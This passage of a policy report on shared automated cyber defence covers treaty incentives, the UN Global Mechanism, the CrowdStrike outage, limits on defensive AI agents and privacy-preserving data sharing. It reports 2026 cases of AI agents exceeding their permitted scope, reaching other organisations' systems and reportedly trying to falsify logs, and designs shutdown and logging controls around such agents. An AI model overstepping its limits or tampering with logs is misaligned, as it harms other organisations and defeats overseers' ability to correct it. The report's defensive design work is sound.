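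The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoided this problem by making it less attractive to stay out. To take effect, the treaty needed at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. Members banned trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund later covered poorer countries' costs. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. In the example of the 20 countries, any trade penalty above 25 makes the holdout worse off than a member.

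The last country is easier to bring in when a takedown fails unless everyone takes part. If 19 countries would contribute 35 each and get nothing without the twentieth, it knows they will stop if it stays out. But this works only if the twentieth country wants the takedown to succeed. If it profits from the criminals' servers, a clause that requires all 20 countries to join gives it a veto. Negotiators should therefore base the minimum membership on which countries' help the defence needs, and make other plans for those that will never agree.

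The UN cybercrime convention can enter into force once 40 countries ratify it, even if they have few servers between them. Its members also disagree about its purpose. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that states still haven't settled how outside groups may take part. China and Russia are already proposing to extend the convention, for instance to cover the deliberate spread of false information using AI. If the treaty expands in this direction, it will lose some of the democracies that a shared defence needs.

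### Coalitions, standards, access and subsidies

The alternatives to a treaty can start with fewer countries:

| Route | Precedent | Works best on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of the willing | Tallinn Mechanism | Countries that already trust each other | Leaves out everyone else |
| Technical standard | Encrypted websites | Free riders, when the adopter also benefits | Slow when the benefit goes to others |
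| Market-access condition | Aviation safety audits | Free riders that need foreign customers | No hold on purely local operators |
| Subsidy to the weakest | Smallpox eradication | Operators and states without money or staff | The payments may never end |

Estonia and nine other states launched the Tallinn Mechanism in December 2023 to coordinate civilian cyber support for Ukraine. Європейська правда's *Норвегія та Фінляндія у 2027 очолять Талліннський механізм для посилення кібербезпеки України* (2026) reports that Spain became the fifteenth member this year and that the mechanism's projects received a further €32.4 million. A treaty would probably not have moved this fast. But the members already agreed about Ukraine, and funding is a poor measure of how many attacks the projects prevented.

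A standard can spread without any agreement between governments, as website encryption did. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, began issuing free website certificates in 2015, and browser makers started to label unencrypted sites as not secure. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 58 per cent in mid-2017 to 81 per cent in early 2020. Website owners who adopted encryption got rid of a warning that put off visitors, but a network that checks its outgoing packets gets no such reward. Anyone proposing a standard should find a way for adopters to benefit directly.

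Aviation regulators use access to their markets as leverage. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. If a government fails, its airlines can't add flights to the United States until it improves. The EU can ban airlines altogether, and in 2007 it banned every Indonesian airline after a series of crashes. It let the national carrier and three others return in 2009 and lifted the rest of the ban in 2018, after Indonesia had improved its supervision. The pressure worked slowly, and Indonesian airlines kept flying at home throughout. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will put similar pressure on companies that export pump controllers to the EU, but this kind of rule can't reach a water utility that has no foreign customers.

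Smallpox eradication is the best precedent for funding the weakest countries. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was still endemic in about 30 countries, most of them poor. Rich countries that had already eliminated it were still paying to vaccinate their own people in case it came back. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. The campaign cost roughly $300 million, about a third of it from abroad, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

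The tools used against smallpox also suited the places that needed them most. Freeze-dried vaccine survived hot climates, and health workers could quickly learn to vaccinate with a simple forked needle. The equivalent for a small utility is protection that works without a security team. But donors could stop paying once smallpox was gone, while new software flaws will keep appearing. A fund for weak operators therefore needs permanent income. It could charge the larger members, who gain most when an intruder can't reach them through a small one.

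These routes work better together, because a market-access condition alone shuts out operators that can't afford to meet it, and a subsidy alone won't persuade those that could pay but refuse to. Organisers can also save money by starting with the few members whose participation would lead the rest to join.

### The UN mechanism and the American withdrawals

The UN now has a permanent forum on how states should behave in cyberspace, usually called the Global Mechanism. In July 2025, after four years of effort, a working group agreed to set it up (Meyer, 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). It works by consensus and can't compel anyone.

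The Global Mechanism's first year has been difficult. At the organisational session in March, Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda, and one meeting ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help run the talks, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society group, warned that progress will slow if states take consensus to mean unanimity. The first full session went ahead in July, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists thematic group meetings for 7 to 11 December.

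States disagree mainly over whether to write binding law. Russia wants a treaty and put forward a draft resolution in October. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it defends at the UN, and that Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the mechanism from outside. Russia called the charges unfounded. The United States told the same committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel had also opposed detailed discussion of AI in the earlier working group.

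A forum this divided won't run a shared defence, but the UN's global directory of national contacts for cyber incidents could help. Namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia itself wants to improve the directory. Regular test messages would cost very little and would catch wrong contact details like those ICANN had during the Conficker outbreak.

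The United States has left some of the bodies that help weaker countries. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The list in the Federal Register (2026) includes the Freedom Online Coalition, the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The Global Forum matters most for coverage because it has over 260 members and partners and coordinates training and other help for national response teams. American money had paid for some of its work in the Western Balkans, the Pacific and South-East Asia.

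A Just Security article predicts that the withdrawal will badly weaken the forum and push some countries towards Russia or China for help. Its writer helped launch the forum and later led it, so he isn't a neutral judge. The United States remains in many other cyber bodies and can still help countries one at a time. Such help tends to go to friendly countries, though, and attackers can work from a weak network anywhere, whether or not its government is friendly to Washington.

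### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held AI talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

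At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, thinks the channel would likely be used if an agent got into websites or other internet resources without permission. To report such an incident, either government first needs a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report to it. The two governments also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other.

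There has been little follow-up. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement.

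Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He may be right, but an incident channel requires only that each side want a phone call before it mistakes an accident for an attack. Neither side has to open its networks, give up spying or trust the other's models.

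The channel has to be fast to be useful. Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory into an American hospital's network. If the laboratory takes a day to tell its ministry, the ministry a day to decide and the diplomats a day to call, the warning arrives after three days. An intruder as fast as the best model in AISI's Zero Energy test would finish on the first day. The two governments should let technical staff send the agent's internet addresses and other traces at once, and leave explanations to the diplomats.

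### What middle powers can do together

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and weren't part of these talks. Chatham House sees two paths for such middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for technology, or they can coordinate with each other. Chatham House prefers coordination, partly because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days after its article appeared, the June export directive cut America's allies off from Anthropic's newest models.

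Chatham House's plan starts from an existing network that shares information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. The plan would strengthen the network so that members can exchange warnings and send response teams across borders. Groups that include companies would also share information, and countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for emergencies, especially if talks between the United States and China stall. Members could also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which want customers' trust and a stable market.

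That bargaining power is the least certain part. Companies may want customers in Nairobi and Tokyo, but the June directive came from the US government, and Anthropic couldn't have waived it for a good client. Coordination is more useful for work that doesn't depend on the best model. Middle powers could start testing patches together, paying for the training the United States has stopped supporting, and making security a condition for selling in their markets, all without waiting for either superpower.

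### Holdouts inside one country

A national government can compel operators in a way no international body can, but usually only one sector at a time. The main American electricity grid has had mandatory cyber security standards since 2008, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day. After ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding rules for pipeline companies within three weeks.

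A US attempt to require cyber security checks on water systems failed in 2023. In March, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include the checks in their regular inspections. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and water industry associations sued, arguing that the agency was exceeding its powers and imposing costs on small towns. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. A power station may therefore meet strict security rules but depend for its cooling water on a utility that faces no comparable ones.

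A planner can find these gaps by asking each member which suppliers could stop it from working, and then who has power over each supplier. Sometimes a regulator has authority over companies in another sector. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks since January 2025, lets financial supervisors inspect the most important technology companies that banks rely on, and fine them if they don't cooperate. Where no regulator has that authority, a large customer can write security requirements into its contracts. The power station could do this with its water utility, but a utility that is the only supplier in the area may refuse, in which case the legislature has to act.

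Compulsion also fails when an operator can't comply. A new law wouldn't give the rural water company's technician more time, and a fine would take money from the budget for her replacement pump. A government that makes joining compulsory should give small operators the service first and start penalties later, when any operator that stays out does so by choice.

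## Limiting what a shared automated defence may do

As more operators join a shared automated defence, a single mistake can disrupt more of them at once. If a faulty rule shuts down one hospital's computers, ambulances can take patients to another, unless every hospital in the region runs the same rule. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables many systems that were supposed to be independent. An ordinary security product caused the best-known example in July 2024.

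### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for intruders on customers' machines. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Rapid updates, which described new attack behaviour to look for, were not released in stages.

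CrowdStrike released a faulty rapid update for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The update affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Customers who had stayed on an older version of CrowdStrike's software as a precaution still received the update, unless their version predated late February.

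CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A template for spotting one type of attack listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for more than four months, because every rule based on the template accepted anything in the 21st position. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. To check it, the software read past the end of the list in memory, which crashed Windows.

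CrowdStrike had several layers of checking, and they all missed the same error. The company had tested the template, but its test rules also accepted anything in the 21st position. The program that checked each new rule assumed that 21 inputs would arrive. Four earlier rules had worked in practice, which made the company overconfident.

Withdrawing the update protected only the machines that hadn't yet received it. Staff had to restore many of the others by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines restored by each date was lower.

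Fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines failed, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described delayed, diverted and cancelled procedures, and outages at local emergency call centres. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that researchers who regularly probed hospitals' internet-facing systems later counted disruptions at at least 759 American hospitals. More than a fifth of the outages they observed involved services that patients use.

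CrowdStrike now sends rapid updates to increasingly large groups of machines, pauses to watch for problems, and lets customers choose when to accept them. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, its software also detects repeated crashes and switches the machine to a safe mode. According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft requires its security partners to release updates gradually. Microsoft also announced a way for their products to run outside the kernel and a tool that sends repairs to machines that can't start.

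The faulty rules were separate from Falcon's AI features, so the failure is weak evidence about AI judgement. But it does show the danger of any central service that can change millions of machines within minutes, including a shared automated defence.

### A hundred wrong actions a day

A defence can also do harm when all of its software works as designed. Suppose a shared system examines a billion events a day, such as logins and network connections. Fifty are real attacks, and the system catches 90 per cent of them. It also acts wrongly on one harmless event in ten million:

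- Right actions: 50 × 0.9 = 45 a day
- Wrong actions: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 a day

Although the system almost never misjudges a harmless event, only 31 per cent of its actions are right. Harmless events outnumber attacks by 20 million to one, so even its tiny error rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks. For nine actions in ten to be right, the error rate would have to fall to one in 200 million harmless events. If the number of attacks fell to five a day, the system would take 4.5 right actions for every 100 wrong ones. An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately by making a hospital's healthy machines look infected so that the defence disconnects them.

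Whether being right 31 per cent of the time is good enough depends on the action. With 45 right actions and 100 wrong ones a day, acting automatically is worthwhile only if a right action prevents at least 2.2 times as much damage as a wrong one causes. Suppose that wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $200 and that isolating an infected one saves $20,000. The system then saves $900,000 a day and wastes $20,000. But if wrongly cutting the control link to a pumping station costs $50,000 and rightly cutting it saves $100,000, the system does $5 million of damage a day to prevent $4.5 million. The system should therefore isolate laptops automatically but ask a person before cutting the link to a pumping station.

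If a shared defence takes 100 wrong actions a day across 1,000 operators, each operator experiences one every ten days on average, which most could tolerate. This average doesn't account for rare errors that hit every operator at once. At that daily rate, ordinary false alarms would cause 365,000 wrong actions in ten years, while one failure the size of CrowdStrike's would affect 23 times as many machines in a single morning. Designers therefore need separate limits for everyday and simultaneous errors.

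### Permissions that an agent can't change

In 2026 several AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, disclosed that their agents had acted outside their permitted scope and reached other organisations' systems. Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue. They argue that the models did what they were told and that nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries, and they blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. Their account explains the break-in better than it explains the agents' reported attempts to falsify logs. Whether or not they are right, instructions alone did not contain the agents.

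Unlike those agents, which had to find a way in, a defensive agent may start with valid credentials for thousands of machines. It could do damage immediately if it overreached in a similar way or if an attacker hijacked it. The limits therefore have to be in the systems around the agent. Telling an agent not to touch pump controllers is much weaker protection than giving it an account that the controllers reject.

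*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, recommends "bounded deployment" as the default for dangerous or irreversible actions. This means the operator restricts what the AI can reach and change, keeps a way to undo its actions, and requires human approval at set points.

Any limit on what a shared automated defence may do can slow its response. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of an incident to confirmed containment, including the time people spend checking an alert and deciding what to do. If a detector raises an alarm within a second but staff need an hour to work out what it means before they can act, containment still takes more than an hour.

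### Permitted actions and how to undo them

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes four principles for automated defence. Operators should set the system's limits in advance, make it hand over to a person above certain thresholds, keep records that outsiders can audit, and coordinate with neighbours across borders. The paper is conceptual and uses an invented power-grid scenario, so designers have to work out the actual numbers for the limits and thresholds themselves.

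A list of permitted actions is the natural starting point, because actions left off it need no further control. In the grid scenario, the system may isolate part of a network or filter traffic, but it may not change the safety logic in controllers or the settings of protection relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. Operators should be able to shorten the list for their own sites, since isolating a computer is usually harmless in a billing office but may be dangerous next to a ventilator.

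Checking an action against the list takes a fraction of a second, but when a new kind of attack needs a response that isn't on the list, operators may take weeks to test and approve one.

When several actions would stop an attack, the system should choose one that staff can undo. It can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, or block an address for 30 minutes instead of permanently. Yazdinejad and colleagues want every automatic action to expire unless a person renews it. Using reversible actions barely delays the first response, but cleanup takes longer because the malware stays on the machine until somebody removes it. The attacker can also try again if nobody renews a block in time.

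Some actions only look reversible. The CrowdStrike update was a small configuration file that the company could replace within minutes, but a machine that had crashed couldn't download the replacement. Before adding an action to the list, the designer should check that staff can undo it while the machine is offline. The designer should also consider physical effects, because reconnecting an infusion pump doesn't give the patient the missed dose.

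### Limits on size and rate

A cap on how fast a system may isolate machines keeps a bad rule from cutting off a whole organisation before somebody can stop it. Suppose the cap at each operator is 20 machines an hour, spaced evenly. If a faulty rule starts isolating healthy machines and somebody stops it after half an hour, the operator has lost at most ten machines.

A shared defence also needs a cap on total actions across all operators, because the same faulty rule running at 1,000 operators can isolate 20,000 machines an hour without exceeding the cap at any one of them. The system in the earlier example takes about 145 actions a day, so 500 in an hour would mean either a huge attack or a serious fault, and either one deserves a person's attention.

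Caps slow the defence most in a real outbreak. With a cap of 20 machines an hour, isolating 500 infected machines would take 25 hours. Duty staff therefore need the power to raise a cap immediately, preferably for one type of action and for a limited time.

### When to ask a person

Yazdinejad and colleagues give a rule for deciding when the system must hand over. It has to stop and ask if

time > T, or confidence < C, or risk > R, or effect on others > X

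where the operator sets the four limits. Any one of them is enough. If nobody answers, the system switches to a mode with fewer powers. Operators should count both the times it asked unnecessarily and the times it should have asked and didn't.

Confidence is the weakest of the four tests because a mistaken or hijacked model may still report high confidence, so a high score should never let the system skip the other three. A separate program should calculate the risk and the effect on others from the operator's own list of equipment, so that the results don't depend on what the agent claims.

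How much an approval delay matters depends on how fast the attack moves. A 20-minute delay is only about 2 per cent of the 15.4 hours that the strongest model typically needed in AISI's Zero Energy test. But a worm that doubles every minute could grow about a millionfold in that time if it didn't run out of machines first. Operators should approve in advance the isolation of machines infected with fast-spreading malware, and keep case-by-case approval for slower intrusions and more disruptive actions.

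Approval also takes staff time. Reviewing all 145 daily actions for ten minutes each would take about 24 hours of work, while reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take less than two and a half. Thapa and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A shared defence can test for it by occasionally sending reviewers a request they should refuse.

The NCSC's framework can help operators estimate how risky an action is, but other official guidance offers little help with these details. Several governments published principles for AI in operational technology in 2025. Thapa and colleagues say that these, like some other frameworks, offer useful principles but limited help with old equipment, continuous operation, vendor-controlled models, and tight safety deadlines. Yazdinejad and colleagues find that neither the G7's nor the OECD's guidance on AI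 sets limits for systems that act in milliseconds.

### Staged release when everyone needs the patch

Staged release means sending an update to a few machines first and extending it only if they keep working. It should cover patches, detection rules, and new versions of the AI model itself. But while the first machines try out the update, most others stay unprotected, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch.

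Suppose a fault affects a share f of all machines. A stage of n machines, chosen at random, will include at least one affected machine with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fault affects a fraction f of machines, a stage of an update's rollout must include about 3/f machines to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. CrowdStrike's fault affected nearly every Windows machine that received the update, so a dozen machines would have been enough to reveal it. A fault that affects one machine in 1,000 needs a stage of about 3,000 machines.

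The sample also has to include every important type of equipment. David Weston of Microsoft says in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that stages protect against false assumptions about things like location and hardware. If the first 3,000 machines are all office laptops, they won't reveal a fault in pump controllers. An urgent patch for ten million machines might go out like this:

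| Stage | Machines | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines that the shared defence owns | 1,000 | 15 minutes |
| A sample from every sector and equipment type | 10,000 | 1 hour |
| A tenth of each operator's machines | 1,000,000 | 2 hours |
| Everyone else | About 9 million | None |

The total wait is three and a quarter hours. The longest worthwhile wait is the expected damage that staging prevents divided by the damage that each hour of waiting causes. If one update in 1,000 would crash all ten million machines, at $500 each, sending every update to everyone at once would cost an average of $5 million per update, and staging would prevent nearly all of it. If attackers aren't using the flaw yet and waiting costs $20,000 an hour, the limit is 250 hours, or about ten days. If they are using it and waiting costs $1 million an hour, the limit is five hours. A worm that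 causes $10 million of damage an hour cuts the limit to 30 minutes, which leaves time only for the test machines and a brief check of the sample.

Starting with the defence's own test machines also keeps a commercial patch away from outsiders for the first 15 minutes. The later stages should then follow quickly. Operators with a main control server and a spare should put them in different stages so that a bad patch can't stop both, although an intruder can still exploit the one waiting for the patch.

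When a patch is rolled out in stages, a temporary rule that blocks attacks on the flaw can protect machines still waiting for the patch. The rule needs a short trial of its own, because CrowdStrike's faulty update consisted of rules like this. A few hours of staging make almost no difference to the slowest operators, who can take hundreds of days to install a patch.

### Shutdown and logs

Staff need to be able to stop an automated defence without relying on systems it controls. If the AI agent running the defence controls the network that carries the stop command, it could block the command by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked it. A safer design gives the agent credentials that expire every hour unless a separate system renews them. Staff can then stop the renewals, and the agent loses its powers within the hour even if it ignores every command. A switch that cancels the credentials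 immediately is also useful in emergencies.

An independent shutdown switch barely slows the defence in normal use, but an attacker who can trigger it will switch off the protection. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown reduces this risk but adds a few minutes. After a shutdown, it is usually sensible to keep existing blocks until a person has reviewed them, and to start no new ones. In 2024 CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to stop a faulty update, but recovery took more than a week, so staff should practise restoring machines as well as using the switch.

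The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Yazdinejad and colleagues want each entry to link the event, the data the system received, its assessment, its action and the model version. Cryptographic protection would reveal later changes, and outside auditors should be able to reconstruct a decision without the operator's help. Writing an entry before each action adds a tiny delay. If the log fails, the system should be able to take only a few emergency actions until somebody repairs the log.

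Even a perfect log can miss some of the AI in use. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Managers at 26 of them described unapproved use of public AI tools as common, in some cases by administrators with wide powers over the network. The researchers found no such tools acting as agents or controlling safety-critical equipment. But if an administrator pastes an AI-written command into a control system, the log may contain the administrator's name and no record of the AI.

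### Two defences that react to each other

Suppose power companies in two neighbouring countries exchange readings about the lines that connect them. The first company's defence detects a suspicious command and blocks 10 connections from the second. The second company's defence detects missing readings and machines repeatedly trying to reconnect, which looks like an attack, so it blocks 15 connections from the first. If each side keeps blocking 1.5 connections for every one it loses, the sixth reply will block about 114. If each side blocks only half as many as it loses, the exchange dies out after about 20 blocked connections in total. Like the spread of a worm, the exchange grows when each blocked connection leads to more than one other on average.

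In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove up the price of a biology textbook by reacting to each other. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense separately, but together they raised the price by 27 per cent a round until it passed $23 million.

Thapa and colleagues describe how protective systems could similarly reinforce a disturbance, but they call the evidence sparse. Only 23 of their sources deal with failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. Nobody has shown two countries' AI defences reinforcing a disturbance in this way. The risk is still worth designing for, because a government that sees its grid lose connections may suspect a deliberate attack before engineers can explain what happened.

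The fourth principle of Yazdinejad and colleagues addresses this with notices to neighbours, agreed channels and common terms. A defence that blocks a foreign connection could, within a fraction of a second, send the neighbour a signed message identifying the connection, the reason for the block and when it will end. The neighbour's system should use the message to explain the missing readings, but shouldn't relax its other checks, because an attacker with a stolen key could send false notices.

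Neighbours should also agree that neither system may respond to a block by imposing a wider one unless a person approves. This requirement would slow the response to a real attack from across the border, so the agreement could exempt a short list of emergency blocks that both companies have tested together. Blocking the most important links may need approval from both states.

### Diversity and what it costs

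If operators use different products, a single fault can't stop them all. Suppose each product has a 2 per cent chance a year of a failure that disables every machine running it, and that products fail independently:

| | One product everywhere | Two products, half the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all machines fail | 2% | 0.04% |
| Chance that half of them fail | 0% | 3.92% |
| Average share of machines that fail | 2% | 2% |

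Diversity makes a total failure 50 times less likely but a partial failure more common, and the average loss stays the same. This is worthwhile if the half that still works can help the other, as when a hospital takes its neighbour's emergency patients. It does little for two water utilities that have no pipe connecting them.

Using two security products instead of one can make intrusions more likely. If an intruder who beats either product can reach the whole shared system, and each product has a 2 per cent chance a year of a flaw that allows this, using both raises the yearly risk from 2 to nearly 4 per cent. Two products also require two sets of training and twice as many updates to test, and each supplier sees fewer attacks to learn from. A small utility with one technician couldn't manage the extra work, so a shared defence should vary products between neighbouring operators and let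 each small operator run a single product.

Products with different names may share the same AI model, cloud provider or update service. For instance, the June export directive would have simultaneously affected any products built on Anthropic's newest models. Buyers should ask suppliers what their products depend on, although Thapa and colleagues say the tools for listing AI components are still immature.

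The cheapest alternative to a second AI defence may be a simple defence without AI, such as fixed blocking rules or manual control of pumps. It would catch fewer attacks, but a bad model update wouldn't disable it. Some of the hospitals whose computers failed in July 2024 kept treating patients by switching to backup procedures they had prepared.

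## Sharing data and control among parties that distrust each other

A hospital that joins a shared automated defence with a foreign power company runs into three problems. Neither wants to show the other where it is vulnerable. Neither will let the other give orders to its machines. And each wants proof that the other is running the protection it promised. Tools exist for all three, but some are much closer to everyday use than others:

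| Problem | Tool | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing weaknesses | Private set intersection, which finds the items that several lists have in common | Browsers use it to check passwords against leaks; comparing many members' network logs is a prototype |
| Revealing weaknesses | Secure multiparty computation, which calculates a result from inputs that stay secret | A few statistical projects use it; shared intrusion detection is a prototype |
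| Revealing weaknesses | Federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with its owners | Phone keyboards use it; intrusion detection across organisations is mostly a prototype |
| Taking orders | Threshold signatures, which need several members to approve a command | Cryptocurrency firms use them; formal standards are still some way off |
| Proving compliance | Attestation, a cryptographic statement by a machine's hardware about which software the machine is running | Routine on recent laptops and cloud servers, rare in operational technology |
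| Proving compliance | Public tamper-evident logs | Routine for website certificates |

### Comparing attack indicators in secret

Suppose the hospital and the power company have each seen one suspicious internet address and want to know whether it is the same one. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) describes a simple form of private set intersection for this. It relies on a kind of encryption that lets people do arithmetic on numbers they can't read. To keep the example small, let each address be a number from 0 to 100, and let the arithmetic wrap around so that 101 counts as 0:

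1. The hospital's address is number 42. It encrypts 42 and sends the result to the power company.
2. The power company's address is number 57. Without decrypting anything, it subtracts 57 and multiplies the result by a secret random number from 1 to 100, say 9.
3. The hospital decrypts the answer. It is −135, which wraps around to 67.

A nonzero answer means the addresses differ. The random multiplier could have produced any number from 1 to 100, so the hospital learns nothing about the 57 from the 67. If both had held 42, the answer would have been zero whatever the multiplier.

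The hospital can still cheat by encrypting an address it has never seen to find out whether the power company has seen it. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that this weakness remains even in versions that prevent other kinds of cheating.

Researchers tested a method for larger groups on a week of real logs from 54 Canadian research and education institutions. The institutions belong to a programme, run by the network provider CANARIE, that treats an outside address as suspicious if it contacts several members within a set time. Members currently send CANARIE their logs in readable form, so it learns far more than it needs.

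In the new method, each member turns every address it has seen into a point on a curve. Members who saw the same address get points on the same curve, which passes through zero. With a threshold of three, it takes three points to determine the curve. A central computer can therefore detect when three members saw the same address by checking whether the curve through their points passes through zero. The check reveals which members saw the address but not the address itself, and it reveals nothing about addresses that only one or two members saw.

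With about 33 institutions taking part, processing an hour of logs took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds in the slowest hour. The best earlier method would have taken days. But the central computer has to try every combination of three members, and the number of combinations grows from 5,456 with 33 members to about 5.9 million with 330. On the same server, processing an hour of logs from 330 members would take roughly 51 hours. A large defence would have to divide its members into smaller groups, and would then miss an attacker who contacts only one or two members in each group.

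The fast version also assumes that no member gives the shared secret key to the central computer. With the key, the computer could test one address after another against every member's logs. A safer version divides the key among several holders, but members need about ten times as long to prepare their data. Neither version can detect false data. Three dishonest members could all report the address of an innocent software supplier, so members should check a matched address before blocking it.

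### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Private set intersection is a special case of secure multiparty computation, which can in principle carry out any calculation on secret inputs. Suppose three operators want to know how many unpatched gateways they have between them. Each splits its count into two random-looking parts that add up to the true number, with totals wrapping around at 100, and sends one part to each of two servers:

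| | True count | Part for server 1 | Part for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 12 | 75 | 37 |
| Water utility | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Bank | 5 | 60 | 45 |
| **Total** | **47** | **53** | **94** |

The servers publish their totals, 53 and 94, which add up to 147 and wrap around to 47, the operators' combined count. Neither server can work out any operator's count from its own column. If the two servers compare columns, they can work out every count, so different organisations that are unlikely to conspire should run them. The group also needs more than two operators, because with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total to learn the other's. Multiplying or comparing secret numbers requires the servers to exchange many more messages than adding them does.

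### Training a detector together

In federated learning, a coordinator sends every member the same model. Each member trains its copy on its own network traffic and returns only the changes to the model's numerical settings. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts another round.

The main benefit is that a member can detect attacks it has rarely or never seen. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, simulated ten oilfield sites with public data covering 14 types of attack. They scored detectors from 0 to 1, giving every type of traffic equal weight, however rare. Detectors that each site trained alone scored 0.54, the federated detector scored 0.71, and one trained on all the sites' pooled data scored 0.72. At the site they examined closely, the share of password attacks detected rose from 38 to 61 per cent. Some attacks stayed hard to detect.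 For example, the federated detector found only about a tenth of attempts to identify a site's systems.

Other tests had similar results. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2025) found that a federated detector for cars' internal networks performed well, though slightly worse than a centrally trained one. The payment network Swift (2025) claims that in a test with 13 banks, using artificial transactions, a collaborative model was twice as effective at detecting fraud as a model trained on a single bank's data.

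Sites that keep their traffic data local and share only updates still reveal something about that traffic. Aljumaily and colleagues could usually tell from the updates alone what kinds of attack a site was experiencing. Their three best guesses included the site's most over-represented type of traffic 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. When each site split its updates between two servers, as in the gateway example, guesses based on one server's share were no better than chance, but the success rate returned to 70 per cent if the two servers worked together.

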